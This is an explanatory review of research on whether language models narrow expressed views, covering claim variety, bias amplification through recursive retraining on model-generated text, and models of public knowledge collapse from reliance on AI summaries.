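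They measured variety as the effective number of claims, which is how many equally common claims would be as varied as the actual mixture. For the doctor question, the shares of 90%, 9% and 1% give an effective number of about 1.43, which would fall only to about 1.37 if the 1% view disappeared. This measure is more sensitive to rare claims than the alignment score, but common claims still dominate it.

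Variety generally rose with newer releases in every family except Qwen, with the largest gains in GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Qwen is also the family in which the gap in human likeness grew, so the gap may not be growing in other developers' models.

Retrieval, in which software finds web pages and adds passages from them to the prompt, raised the effective number of claims from about 940 to about 1,600 in the researchers' statistical model. Larger models produced less varied claims than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more.

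All the models were still less varied than basic web search. Up to 40 Google results per topic had an average effective number of 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the most varied model. Wright and colleagues consider this 18.7% gap a minimum because of how they matched the sample sizes. Search results can include model-written pages, though, so they are not a purely human baseline. The benefit of retrieval could also shrink if such pages came to dominate the results.

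Retrieval helped more on American topics than on topics from many other countries, probably because the search ran from the United States. Models' claims about local topics matched the English Wikipedia better than the local-language Wikipedia for five of eight countries, and the reverse wasn't clearly true for any of the eight. This matters for moral views too, since a community may discuss its own disputes mainly in its own language.

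This is good evidence against the idea that each generation of models must be narrower than the last. It is only indirect evidence about values, because a model's essays can contain more factual claims without expressing more moral positions. One essay on the doctor question might describe the history of informed consent, another how patients react to bad news, and a third the law in different countries, and all three might conclude that a doctor must never lie. People who agree on every fact can also disagree about what a doctor should do.

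Claims and values are still related. Some of the topics were contentious, including pornography and nuclear weapons, and a sentence such as "some ethicists think patients may waive their right to the truth" counts as a claim. But Wright and colleagues did not separate such claims from the others. They also chose only topics with a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, so the study provides little evidence about obscure disputes, where views are most at risk of disappearing.

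### How the test affects the result

In a multiple-choice test, a model can't explain several positions or say that the answer depends on circumstances. Santurkar and colleagues found that tuned models declined to answer as little as 1–2% of the time, although developers train them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues. In a conversation, the same models might have given a balanced overview. The researchers left open whether their results apply to ordinary use.

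Free text is closer to how people use models, but it is harder to score. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes several recent attempts to score it. One, PluralEval, extracts the separate opinions in an online discussion, groups similar ones, and uses a model to judge which groups an answer covers.

Coverage alone can mislead, since a model could score well by listing every position imaginable. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends also measuring validity, the proportion of a model's positions that people really hold or consider defensible. An answer that listed six positions on the doctor question, including the three real ones, would have 100% coverage and 50% validity. Both figures depend on who drew up the list of real positions. If nobody on the panel had heard of the conditional answer, a model would lower its validity score by including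 it and lose no coverage by leaving it out.

A model can also make every point that belongs to a view without ever combining them into that view. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) compared model-written book reviews with reviews from Goodreads. They grouped sentences that made similar points, and grouped whole reviews by the combination of points they made. When they asked Gemini 2.5 to write from the perspectives of many different people, its reviews covered 98% of the individual points but only 34% of the combinations. A separate set of human reviews covered 98% of the combinations.

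Book reviews differ from moral arguments, but moral positions also combine several points. For example, the conditional answer to the doctor question combines a general objection to lying with the idea that patients may give up their right to the truth. A model's answers could often include both points without ever combining them into that position.

Political balance is different from coverage. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to be less politically neutral. Moving a model towards the political centre therefore may not widen the range of views it expresses.

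Researchers also get different results when they ask a model to take a particular point of view. Santurkar and colleagues tried this with 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They described each group in three ways and used whichever description worked best for each question. Most models' answers moved a little closer to the group's, but the models still represented some groups better than others. In the study of Reddit dilemmas, giving models an age and gender didn't improve on the best single models.

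More specific instructions worked better. Russo and colleagues gave models sets of values drawn at random from the reasons that people had offered on similar topics. The average gap in verdicts fell to 8 points, from 22 for the best earlier method, and the ten most common values' share of mentions fell from 81.6% to 51.3%. Models can therefore use many values that they rarely bring up unprompted. But the instructions came from the same comments that the models' answers were compared with, so the models had help that an ordinary user would not provide.

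A model's ability to express other perspectives on request can also weaken. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) reports experiments where the training signal favoured one of two opposing perspectives, such as one end of a scale of cultural values. With more training, or a weaker penalty for moving away from the base model, the favoured perspective increasingly dominated the default answers, and the model became harder to steer towards other perspectives. Both effects appeared with supervised fine-tuning and with two kinds of preference training. The signal was one-sided by design, so the experiments don't show how far commercial models have lost this ability. Still, the results make it risky to assume that a model can always express a view missing from its usual answers when asked.

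One narrow model would matter less if other models were narrow in different ways. Russo and colleagues tested this with ten models from six families, drawing each verdict from a randomly chosen model. This mixed panel was 22 points from the human shares on average, hardly closer than the best single model, which was 23 points away.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern using 5,728 dilemmas from Reddit forums on careers, friendship, and advice for men and for women. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to choose between two courses of action, and the researchers labelled each action by the main value behind it. All three models chose exploration and personal growth over care and connection more often than the reverse. But the models could not explain their forced choices, and the study did not record what people would have chosen.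 The models may share a bias, or they may simply have chosen as most people would.

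## What happens to political and social views over several rounds of retraining?

People express a wider range of views than current models do, but one generation of training is enough to explain that gap. To test whether the gap grows when models learn from one another, several research teams have repeatedly retrained small models on model-generated text and measured political lean or gender stereotypes after each round. In one experiment, political text became more neutral, and in another it moved to the right. The direction of the shift seems to depend on what the model already tended to write, and its size seems to depend on the sampling method and how much human text the model is given.

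### When feedback amplifies a bias

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, work out when retraining on a model's own outputs makes a bias worse. In their example, a program tags photographs of women who work in healthcare. Two-thirds of the women in its training data are nurses and one-third are doctors, and nothing in the photographs distinguishes them. A program that always chooses the most probable tag will call every woman a nurse. If users post the tagged photographs and developers train the next version on them, the share of nurses in the data rises each time. A program that draws its tags at random, in the proportions it has learned, leaves the share at two-thirds. Always choosing the most probable tag is still more accurate here, as it often is when questions have right answers. It is right 67% of the time, compared with about 56% for random draws.

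For the general case, Taori and Hashimoto imagine a data set that starts with human examples. Each round adds *m* new examples from people and *k* from the latest model, and the next model trains on everything so far. They call a training method consistently calibrated if the average bias of a model's output differs from that of its training data by no more than a small amount, δ (delta). If this holds for whatever data the loop produces, the bias of the output can never differ from that of the original human data by more than

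δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*.

Suppose the model always exaggerates by the full δ in the same direction. Its new examples then have all the excess bias in the training data, plus another δ. The human examples have no excess, so they dilute it. The excess in the training data stops growing when it reaches δ × *k*/*m*, and the model's output is then biased by a further δ. If δ is 2 percentage points, the output can drift by up to 4 points when half the new examples are human, and by up to 20 points when a tenth are. With no new human examples, the drift has no limit.

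The result assumes that people keep supplying examples with the original bias and giving models the same kinds of photographs or prompts. It also sets only an upper bound and doesn't predict which way a model will drift.

Taori and Hashimoto tested language models on prompts that tend to produce toxic text. Toxicity and repetition both increased as the models were retrained on their own output, but much less when the models sampled at random than when they used beam search, which looks for the most probable text. Beam search was more stable when the model was trained until it had nearly memorised its training data (overfitting). Such a model tends to reproduce the proportions in its data even when it always picks its top answer. In a separate test on images, retraining made classifiers both more accurate and more biased.

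### Senators' tweets over 20 generations

Kovač and colleagues tracked political lean through a much longer chain of retraining. They started with about 95,000 tweets that US senators posted in 2021 and had the large language model Llama 3.3 70B score each one from 0 (radical left) to 100 (radical right). They then split the tweets into left-wing and right-wing groups and built five data sets, in which left-wing tweets made up 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the total.

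For each data set, the researchers trained a chain of 20 generations of models and repeated the chain five times. The first model in a chain was trained on 8,000 human tweets, and each later model on 4,000 tweets drawn from a growing pool of human and model-written ones. Every generation started from a fresh copy of one of four base models, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters, so a model could influence later ones only through the text it wrote.

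Over the generations, the shares of far-left and far-right tweets fell and the share of neutral tweets rose, while the shares of moderately left and moderately right tweets stayed about the same. The share with no political content barely increased, and the tweets' quality and diversity of meaning fell only slightly.

The effect on the average depended on the starting mix. Strongly left-wing and strongly right-wing mixes became more moderate. A moderately left-wing mix moved further left, and a moderately right-wing mix ended up on the left.

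These three outcomes could have a single cause. Suppose every chain drifts towards a score of 45 (an invented figure), slightly left of neutral. A chain that starts at 20 or 80 becomes more moderate, one that starts at 48 moves further left, and one that starts at 55 changes sides. The data fit this general pattern. When the researchers left out the neutral tweets, the point at which a chain barely moved was further to the left. They suggest that chains tend to drift both towards neutral text and towards the left. Kovač and colleagues cite an earlier paper on models that pass texts along a chain, *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez and colleagues, 2024), which also describes a point that draws chains towards it.

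Using several base models did not prevent the drift. Chains that used only one of the four models gave similar results, though Falcon's moved slightly further left than the others and Llama's moved slightly less.

The sampling settings may explain part of the loss of extreme tweets. The researchers used a high temperature, 1.5, but also discarded any token less than a fifth as probable as the most probable one. If we apply these settings to whole answers to the doctor question, "only if asked" disappears in the first generation, because even after the high temperature raises its relative probability, it is only about a twentieth as probable as "never". The researchers report only this combination of settings, so we can't tell how much the cut-off contributed.

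The political scores are also uncertain. Kovač and colleagues checked their scoring model's quality ratings against human ratings, but they report no such check for political lean. The same model sorted the original tweets and scored the new ones, so any systematic mistake would affect both the sorting and the scoring. A score of 50 could also mean either a centrist position or no position at all, as in a tweet that thanks the staff of a local hospital. On the doctor question, a similar drift might replace all three answers with the remark that these are difficult conversations, in which case the majority view would lose ground along with the minority views.

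### Separate shifts in different parts of the web

The political experiment used only one kind of text, but in another experiment Kovač and colleagues trained models on a mix of tweets, Reddit posts and Wikipedia paragraphs. They ran chains on 200 of these mixed data sets and had every model write all three kinds of text. They then tested whether six properties of the human text, including quality, length and variety of vocabulary, predicted how much quality and diversity the generated text would lose. Of the 21 statistically significant links, 18 were between a property of one kind of text and losses in that same kind, and only three were between different kinds.

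The contrast is stronger than it looks, because there were 36 possible links within a kind of text and 72 between kinds. At the usual 5% threshold, we would expect three or four of the 72 to be significant by chance. The experiment therefore provides almost no evidence that the properties of one kind of text affect what happens to another.

If views behave the same way, plentiful human text on mainstream sites would do little to protect the views of a small community whose own forum had filled with model-written posts. Damage to that forum would also be unlikely to spread. But this experiment measured quality and diversity, not views, and its prompts specified which kind of text to write. A chatbot answering the doctor question gets no such instruction and may draw on all three kinds.

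The content of the human text mattered too. In 1,600 chains that each used a single source, higher-quality text lost less of its quality and diversity. Text with more varied vocabulary lost more of both, while text with more varied meaning lost less quality. Chains with up to 20 models in each generation gave broadly the same results as chains with one, which partly answers the objection that, in reality, many models produce the text that later models train on.

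The effect of the mix of human and model text also varied by source. With general tweets, the researchers found almost no loss when models wrote a sixteenth of the text added in each round. The losses grew at an eighth and a quarter and levelled off at about half. But with Wikipedia paragraphs, the losses were greatest at intermediate shares. The researchers suggest that a model learns more readily from text that resembles what it would have written anyway, so the human text in an even mixture has less influence than its share would imply. A simple simulation with this kind of bias produced the same pattern.

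### GPT-2's move to the right

*Bias Amplification* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, became steadily more right-leaning as it was retrained on news articles it had generated. The researchers began with 1,518 articles from US outlets, a third each from outlets rated left, centre and right. As in the experiment by Shumailov and colleagues, the model continued 64-token blocks of text to produce the next training set, but it always chose the most probable next token. They repeated this for ten generations, then used a classifier trained on human-written news articles to rate the political lean of the generated ones. The figures below come from a revised preprint of the paper, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024).

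| Articles | Share leaning right |
|---|---|
| Human articles | 33.3% |
| GPT-2 before fine-tuning | 46.8% |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the human articles | 53.7% |
| Sixth generation (the peak) | 67.6% |
| Tenth generation, keeping 10% of the real articles each round | 41.9% |
| Tenth generation, accumulating all earlier data | 42.7% |

About 35% of the articles were centrist throughout the retraining. When the right-leaning share peaked, almost none leaned left, compared with a third of the human-written articles. Most of that drop came before any retraining, since only about 5% of the articles GPT-2 wrote before fine-tuning leaned left.

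The later measurements are not very reliable, because the text was breaking down. By the tenth generation, one article about immigration consisted largely of "the president" repeated, and the classifier gave it a 58% chance of leaning right. Scores from a classifier trained on real news don't mean much for text like this, so the collapse in quality could have produced some of the apparent change in politics.

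The paper's conclusion about keeping human text changed between versions. According to an early version from 2024, keeping some real articles or accumulating all the data reduced both the collapse in quality and the growth of bias. According to the published abstract, bias continues to grow even when collapse is under control. In the revised preprint, both methods still worked well on the balanced articles, as the table shows. The new conclusion is based on an additional run in which all 1,518 human articles came from centre-rated outlets. With 10% of the real articles kept in each round, text quality held up, but the share of centre-leaning output rose from 72.9% to 88.2%.

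That run is weak evidence for the conclusion, because a model that copied its human data perfectly would have written only centre-leaning articles. Taori and Hashimoto measure amplification as the distance between a model's output and the original human data, and this distance shrank from about 27 points to about 12. The model may have exaggerated the most common lean in its own output, as sharpening would cause, but it also became more like its human data. The run therefore doesn't show that human text fails to keep a model close to that data.

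A simulation in the preprint supports a narrower version of the claim. Wang and colleagues repeatedly fitted a curve to 100,000 points drawn from the previous curve, a sample large enough that chance had almost no effect. When they gave more weight to points that were more probable under the previous curve, the curve narrowed and moved towards the bias of a "pre-trained" starting curve. It stayed the same without the weighting. The weighting squares the model's probabilities, as sampling at a temperature of 0.5 does, so this is another case of narrowing caused by sharpening rather than by chance losses in sampling.

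The paper also argues that different parts of the network are responsible for bias and for collapse. Across 66 versions of GPT-2, the researchers looked for neurons (small computing units in the network) whose weights changed along with political lean or text quality. Of 9,216 neurons, 3,243 tracked lean, 1,033 tracked quality and 389 tracked both, close to the overlap of about 364 expected if the two groups were unrelated. This fits the idea that lean and quality change separately, but a correlation can't show that any of these neurons caused either change.

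GPT-2 probably moved in a different direction from the models in the senators' experiment because it started with a different leaning. When given balanced articles to continue, it already wrote far more right-leaning than left-leaning text. It also always chose the most probable token, a sampling method that Taori and Hashimoto identify as risky. The sampling method can't be the whole explanation, because the early version of the paper also reports a move to the right with nucleus sampling. Overfitting, the remedy that had stabilised beam search, helped GPT-2 only in the early generations and made its text even worse.

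### Gender stereotypes in biographies

A third experiment tested a social stereotype instead of political lean. In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) trained the half-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. They then retrained it for five rounds on biographies it had generated. In the recursive version, each round continued from the previous round's model and discarded the older synthetic text.

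The researchers tested each model on human-written biographies that were not in its training data. The model had to choose between the person's real profession and a related one, for example between nurse and physician. For each profession, the researchers compared the model's accuracy for men and for women. The equal-opportunity gap is the root mean square of these differences, a kind of average in which gaps that favour men don't cancel out gaps that favour women. The researchers also gave the models MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge with four options per question.

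The model produced its biographies in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued a human biography from its first 30 tokens. In few-shot generation, it wrote a complete biography after seeing three human examples. A control model was trained only on the human biographies in every round. Round 0 refers to the model after its first training on human text.

| Training text | Measure | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
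|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded | Gap (points) | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
| Seeded | MMLU (%) | 42.1 | 42.0 | 39.5 | 35.5 | 33.8 | 32.1 |
| Few-shot | Gap (points) | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Few-shot | MMLU (%) | 42.1 | 40.6 | 38.8 | 29.2 | 26.9 | 24.6 |
| Human only | Gap (points) | 13.2 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 12.4 | 12.6 | – |
| Human only | MMLU (%) | 42.1 | 40.3 | 38.2 | 36.3 | 34.6 | – |

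With seeded generation, some stereotypes became very strong. By the fifth round, the model recognised female nurses 43 points more often than male nurses, up from 9 points at the start. It recognised male attorneys 49 points more often than female attorneys, up from about 20. The model was choosing between nurse and physician in the first case and between attorney and paralegal in the second, so it was much more likely to mistake a male nurse for a physician, or a female attorney for a paralegal, than to make the same mistake about the other sex.

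Proskurina and colleagues also restarted from the same initial model in every round, so that only the synthetic text carried over. With seeded generation, the gap rose to 17.5 points in the first round and ended at 17.9, with no clear trend in between. The first round of synthetic text therefore caused most of the increase. With few-shot generation, the gap grew more steadily and ended at 18.9.

In both versions of the experiment and with both ways of writing, the gap was above its starting value after every round of synthetic training, while in the human-only control it was always below. This is good evidence that the synthetic biographies strengthened the stereotype, but the size of the effect is uncertain because the paper reports no repeat runs. Results for single professions also fluctuated a lot from round to round. In the seeded recursive chain, the gap for physicians was 5 points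 in the third round, 44 in the fourth and 12 in the fifth.

In seeded generation, people wrote almost half of each biography, but their text is the opening, which serves as a prompt, and the model writes the rest. In Taori and Hashimoto's terms, no human-written continuations enter the data to dilute the model's errors, so nothing limits how far the bias can grow.

### Whether bias worsens before quality

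Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of model collapse appear. If so, a developer who monitored only quality would notice the problem too late. The recursive chains only partly support their conclusion. In the first seeded round, the gap rose by 2.7 points while the MMLU score barely changed. But over the next two rounds, MMLU fell by more than 6 points while the gap stayed almost the same.

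MMLU is also a poor sign of collapse in this experiment. It fell to 34.6% in the human-only control, almost as low as the 33.8% the seeded chain reached after the same number of rounds. Most of the seeded chain's decline therefore probably came from training repeatedly on only biographies, not from the synthetic text. The few-shot chain declined much further, to about the score expected from guessing. Its gap shrank at the same time, but it also became worse at identifying professions, so the smaller gap doesn't mean the model had become fairer in any useful sense.

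The best evidence for the claim comes from the runs that restarted from the same model. After five rounds, the gap had grown by about 5 or 6 points, while MMLU scores had fallen by only 3 points with seeded generation and 5 with few-shot generation. But MMLU scores in these runs began to fall by the second round, so bias and ability were changing at roughly the same time.

The paper also reports that perplexity improved as fairness got worse, falling from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded recursive chain. But the researchers measured each model's perplexity on the text it had just trained on. A model's own output is easier to predict than human writing, so a lower figure doesn't show that the model was getting better. Perplexity also fell in the human-only control, because the model trained on the same biographies repeatedly, and it fell in the GPT-2 experiment while the articles turned into gibberish.

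Two other measures of stereotyping disagreed, so whether bias grew first, or grew at all, depends partly on the test. On SoFA, which compares the probabilities a model assigns to stereotypes about different groups, the bias score doubled over the five seeded recursive rounds. CrowS-Pairs uses pairs of nearly identical sentences and measures how often a model assigns the higher probability to the stereotyped version. That share fluctuated and ended slightly lower, at 55.6%, down from 57.8%.

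### From political lean to moral views

None of these experiments tracks moral views from one generation of models to the next. Political lean is a weak substitute, because a position such as "only if asked in advance" has no obvious place on a left–right scale. The stereotype experiment measures how well a model recognises people's professions, which is even less related to moral views.

The formula for feedback still helps show what such an experiment would have to measure. Suppose a model gives each answer to the doctor question at a rate within half a percentage point of that answer's share in the training data, and humans write half of all new text. Each answer's share can then drift by at most 1 percentage point. A view that 30% of people hold would keep at least a 29% share, but a view that 1% hold could disappear.

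An experiment would therefore need much more precise measurements than these studies made. Kovač and colleagues scored 250 texts in each generation. With that many, the measured share of a view that appears in 1% of texts would typically be off by about 0.6 percentage points, more than the error that could eliminate the view. Reducing the uncertainty to 0.1 points would take about 10,000 answers to the same question in every generation.

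## Could reliance on AI summaries narrow what the public knows?

Even if developers never retrained another model, minority views could fade from public life because people might come to rely on AI answers that left those views out. Libraries would still hold the books defending these views, but fewer people would read them, and eventually few would know the views existed.

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) defines knowledge collapse as a progressive narrowing of the information available to people, and of what they think is available and worth having. Peterson distinguishes what people could find out from what comes to mind when they think. For example, all the world's biologists, working with archives, could compile a far longer list of animals than the public could produce from memory in a day. Knowledge collapse mainly concerns the public's list. Peterson also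 counts values and beliefs as knowledge, even false or inconsistent ones, so the term covers moral views.

Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, use "knowledge collapse" in a different sense, to describe models that become less accurate about facts over rounds of training on model-generated text while their writing stays fluent. Their result is about model quality and provides no evidence about what people know.

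### How Peterson's model works

Peterson's model simulates 25 people trying to learn about the world. A bell-shaped curve with slightly heavy tails represents everything there is to know, with common ideas near the middle and rare ones in the tails. Peterson presents the curve as a metaphor and doesn't claim that truth has this shape.

In each round, every person chooses to learn from a full-cost source, learn from a cheaper AI source, or do nothing. The full-cost source, which stands for reading a whole book or searching an archive, gives a random point from the entire curve. The AI source gives a random point from the middle of the curve, by default within 0.75 standard deviations of the mean, which leaves out more than 40% of the curve. A source that left out the rarest 40% of answers to the doctor question would give only "never".

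People can't tell in advance how useful a point will be, so they estimate each source's value from recent results. After each round, they move that estimate a small part of the way (5% by default) towards the latest result. They also differ in how much they expect to gain from learning, so some will pay for the full-cost source when others won't.

In Peterson's model, public knowledge is a smooth curve fitted to the 100 most recent points from any source. A person's reward depends on how far their point moves this curve towards the true one. Peterson compares this to a patent, which rewards an inventor for adding something new. If the public has neglected the tails, a point from the tails earns more, which gives people a reason to pay the full cost.

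But every point is added to the public curve, including those that move it away from the truth. Peterson argues that the public has too little attention to assess each claim separately. Someone who uses the AI source therefore slightly harms everyone else by adding to the middle of the curve and thinning its tails.

Peterson measures how far public knowledge is from the truth with the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. For a question with separate answers, it is

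√(1 − Σ√(*pq*)),

where *p* and *q* are an answer's shares in the two distributions and Σ means that we add up the results for all the answers. If the true shares for the doctor question are 90%, 9% and 1%, a public that forgot only the 1% answer would be at a distance of 0.07. A public that forgot both minority answers would be at 0.23.

### What a discount does

By default, the simulation runs for 100 rounds, and a new generation of people arrives every ten. Peterson reports these distances after nine generations.

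| Price of the AI source | Distance from the truth |
|---|---|
| Same as the full-cost source | 0.09 |
| 20% cheaper | 0.22 |
| 50% cheaper | 0.40 |

The paper's main result is that a 20% discount leaves public beliefs 2.3 times further from the truth, which fits these figures, allowing for rounding. The paper reports a factor of 3.2 for the 50% discount, but the printed distances imply about 4.4.

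A distance of 0.22 is roughly what we would get if the public forgot both minority answers to the doctor question. Forgetting only the conditional answer would give a distance of 0.07, which is less than the 0.09 that occurs even with no discount. The headline figure therefore reflects large losses from the tails, and we can learn very little from it about whether a 1% view would survive.

The 20% discount is also only an example. Reading a two-paragraph summary instead of a book saves far more than 20% of the effort, and larger discounts produced larger distances.

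### Why generations matter

A generation here is a new group of learners, not a round of model training. Without generational change, the distribution of public knowledge thins outside the AI source's limits and then stabilizes. It ends up clearly farther from the true distribution when new generations arrive, and it makes little difference whether they arrive every three rounds or every 20.

The loss compounds because each generation treats the public knowledge it inherits as the full range of what there is to know. Even people who search without relying on AI then look only within that range, and the range the AI source covers shrinks in proportion. Peterson suggests people might reason that if neglected ideas had been worth anything, somebody would already have looked into them.

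In an extreme case, everyone uses only the AI source. If the true curve is an ordinary bell curve and each generation starts from a new bell curve with the spread it inherited, the standard deviation falls to about 42% of its original value after one generation, 17% after two and 7% after three. This is the same sharpening as before, except that people pass the narrowed distribution on to the next generation. In the actual simulation, some people keep using the full-cost source, which slows the decline.

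Peterson says the generations could also be read as layers of AI use. Someone might read an AI summary of an AI-written article that drew on Wikipedia pages people had edited with AI. These layers could build up within days, whereas generations of people take decades.

### What the result depends on

The effect depends heavily on how narrow the AI source is. Peterson finds a minimal effect if the source leaves out only what lies more than two standard deviations from the mean, about 5% of the curve. He also tested whether real models favour well-known ideas in moral philosophy. He asked four models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Sonnet, what human well-being depends on according to philosophers, and matched their answers to a list of 2,693 thinkers and traditions. Across all the prompts, Aristotle received 4,779 mentions, Martha Nussbaum 1,080, and Avicenna, one of the best-known Islamic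 philosophers, 83.

The wording of the request made a large difference. On a scale where 1 means that every entry appears equally often, the plainest question scored an average of 0.55, while asking for thinkers from one named region at a time scored 0.86. Adding the word "diverse" did not help. Some unevenness is reasonable, since Aristotle wrote at length about well-being and a perfectly even list would include every minor author as often as him. These models are now old, and Wright and colleagues found that the factual claims in models' answers have since become more varied.

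The result also depends on people not realising what the AI source leaves out. Peterson notes that if learners knew exactly where the cut-offs were, they could work out the full curve statistically. He doubts that anyone could do this with real AI text, but a reader who suspects that summaries drop unusual positions can still ask about those positions or look elsewhere.

The model's most questionable assumption is that a new generation can't look beyond the knowledge it inherits. People do lose knowledge, and Peterson's examples include the ancient Roman recipe for concrete. But historians also recover forgotten texts, and someone who opens an archive untouched for fifty years can still find something unexpected. In the model, that person would find only what the public already considered possible.

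### Why people might avoid the collapse

Peterson built the model partly to study how people could prevent the loss. Unlike language models, which can't choose their training data, people can choose what to read. If everyone relies on summaries, the knowledge that summaries omit becomes scarcer and more valuable, so some people will make the effort to find it.

In the simulation, this works if people update their estimates quickly. They then see that points from the tails have become more valuable and return to the full-cost source, which makes up for a fairly large discount. If they barely update, the tails thin out even though exploring them is rewarded.

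Peterson suggests that for every hundred people who read a one-paragraph summary of a book, someone should read the book and point out what the summary distorts. He also mentions public subsidies for neglected knowledge, like those governments already give to universities and the arts. He warns against AI systems that rely on one another's summaries, but doesn't argue for a ban on AI.

### When good advice discourages learning

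Peterson's AI source is harmful because it leaves things out. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) describe a collapse that could happen even if AI gave excellent, unbiased advice.

In the model, general knowledge is useful to everyone, while context-specific knowledge is about one person's situation. A doctor, for example, needs to understand both how a disease works and what is wrong with a particular patient. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning that each is worth more when we have more of the other. The model assumes an extreme version of this, in which context-specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

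In each period, people decide how much effort to put into learning. Their effort teaches them about their own situation and adds a little to the community's shared knowledge. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug gets a working program, and if she publishes the explanation, it also helps anyone with the same problem. She gains almost nothing from this benefit to others, which economists call an externality, so she ignores it when deciding how hard to work.

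Agentic AI, meaning AI that can recommend or take actions for a particular user, then supplies context-specific knowledge. Because people can get good advice easily, they put less effort into learning and add less to the community's general knowledge. That knowledge also goes out of date as the world changes. With less general knowledge, people gain less from learning about their own situations, so they put in even less effort.

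Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people react to a lower return on effort. In the model, the dividing line is an elasticity of 4, at which a 10% fall in the return cuts effort by about a third.

Suppose that general knowledge is already scarce and then halves. The effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter of its previous level, because a smaller stock loses less each period. The return on effort falls to about 71%. If the elasticity of effort with respect to its return is 2, people's effort falls to a half, which is more than the quarter needed, so general knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, effort falls to an eighth, which is too little, and general knowledge declines towards zero.

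When the elasticity is above 4, the outcome also depends on the AI's accuracy. Below a certain accuracy, the community keeps a large stock of general knowledge if it starts above a tipping point, and otherwise loses it all. The tipping point rises as the AI becomes more accurate. Above that level of accuracy, the community loses all its general knowledge wherever it starts.

When the elasticity is below 4, there is no such trap. More accurate AI advice still gradually reduces the stock of general knowledge, which approaches zero if accuracy rises without limit. A moderately accurate AI can therefore leave people better off than a very accurate one, although each person would always choose the more accurate advice.

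### Ways out of the economic model

Acemoglu and colleagues find that sharing human-made knowledge more widely always helps, because each person's effort then benefits more people. But the protection from wider sharing grows slowly. In very large communities, doubling the AI accuracy they can withstand requires roughly squaring the number of people who pool their knowledge.

Institutions can help by making the effort people put into learning depend less on whether AI can advise them. Doctors, for example, have to complete years of training regardless. The paper also considers suspending AI advice until general knowledge recovers, then capping its accuracy. People would have to accept worse advice now, and later generations would get most of the benefit.

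AI might also produce general knowledge itself. The basic version of the model rules this out, but an extension adds a steady flow of AI discoveries. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but it can settle at a low level. More accurate personal advice still lowers it. According to the paper, such discoveries are most plausible where a computer can check the answer, as in games or formal proofs. Nobody has a comparable way to check the answer to the doctor question.

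*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that nobody has measured the elasticity that the result depends on. This is a serious gap because the model predicts a sudden collapse on one side of a threshold and only gradual erosion on the other. The paper also criticises the fixed division of knowledge into two kinds and points to a long history of similar alarms about new technology. Peterson mentions some of these himself, including a twelfth-century Chinese scholar's complaint that books had caused a decline in scholarship.

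Personal advice may be useful even to people who lack the general knowledge behind it. A patient can benefit from a well-chosen drug without knowing how it works. If an AI could supply both the general understanding and the judgment about the individual, people might be much less informed without making worse daily decisions. But they would find it hard to tell when the AI was wrong.

### Narrower beliefs or vaguer ones

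The two models describe almost opposite kinds of collapse. In Peterson's formal definition, the variance of knowledge shrinks to zero as everyone comes to know the same few things, so the public's beliefs become too narrow. In the economic model, variance measures the community's uncertainty about a single general fact, and in a collapse it grows without limit, leaving the public with hardly any reliable shared beliefs.

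On the doctor question, Peterson's mechanism would make people forget two of the three answers because summaries mentioned only "never". Under the economic mechanism, a chatbot might give doctors good advice on what to tell each patient, taking full account of what the patient had asked for. Doctors might then stop discussing the general question with one another, and the arguments for all three answers, including "never", would become less familiar.

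The remedies differ too. An AI source that covered the whole range of views would solve Peterson's problem, whatever its price. In the economic model, better advice causes the problem, and a fuller summary would help only if it led people to contribute more general knowledge of their own. Evidence that people have stopped contributing to a shared resource supports the economic mechanism, but it doesn't show that their beliefs have narrowed.

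Neither mechanism depends on retraining, but retraining could add to both. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) describes a social dilemma in which each person gains from using AI, but the large amount of model-generated text that results makes later models worse for everyone.

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a combined signal back to them. If the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting people's beliefs reliably improves learning across a broad range of circumstances. Separate AIs trained on local or topic-specific data do improve learning, and replacing them with a single global AI makes it worse in at least one respect. This suggests that a few chatbots serving the whole world could be worse than many specialised ones. The result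 is theoretical, however, and measures learning against a correct answer.

### How much people rely on AI answers

The clearest evidence of changing habits comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers publicly answer one another's questions. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25% decline in public knowledge sharing there. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on the site by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues as strong evidence that people were turning to generative AI for help instead. They also cite a 2025 study by Lyu and colleagues, which found that people read and wrote fewer Wikipedia articles in areas where ChatGPT is a good substitute.

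These findings fit the economic model well, because they show people contributing less to knowledge that others could use. They are weaker evidence for Peterson's model. A programmer who asks a chatbot about a bug may get a narrower or wider set of solutions than the website would have offered, and we can't determine which from a count of posts. Programming is also an unusually favourable case for AI, since people can run the code to see whether it works.

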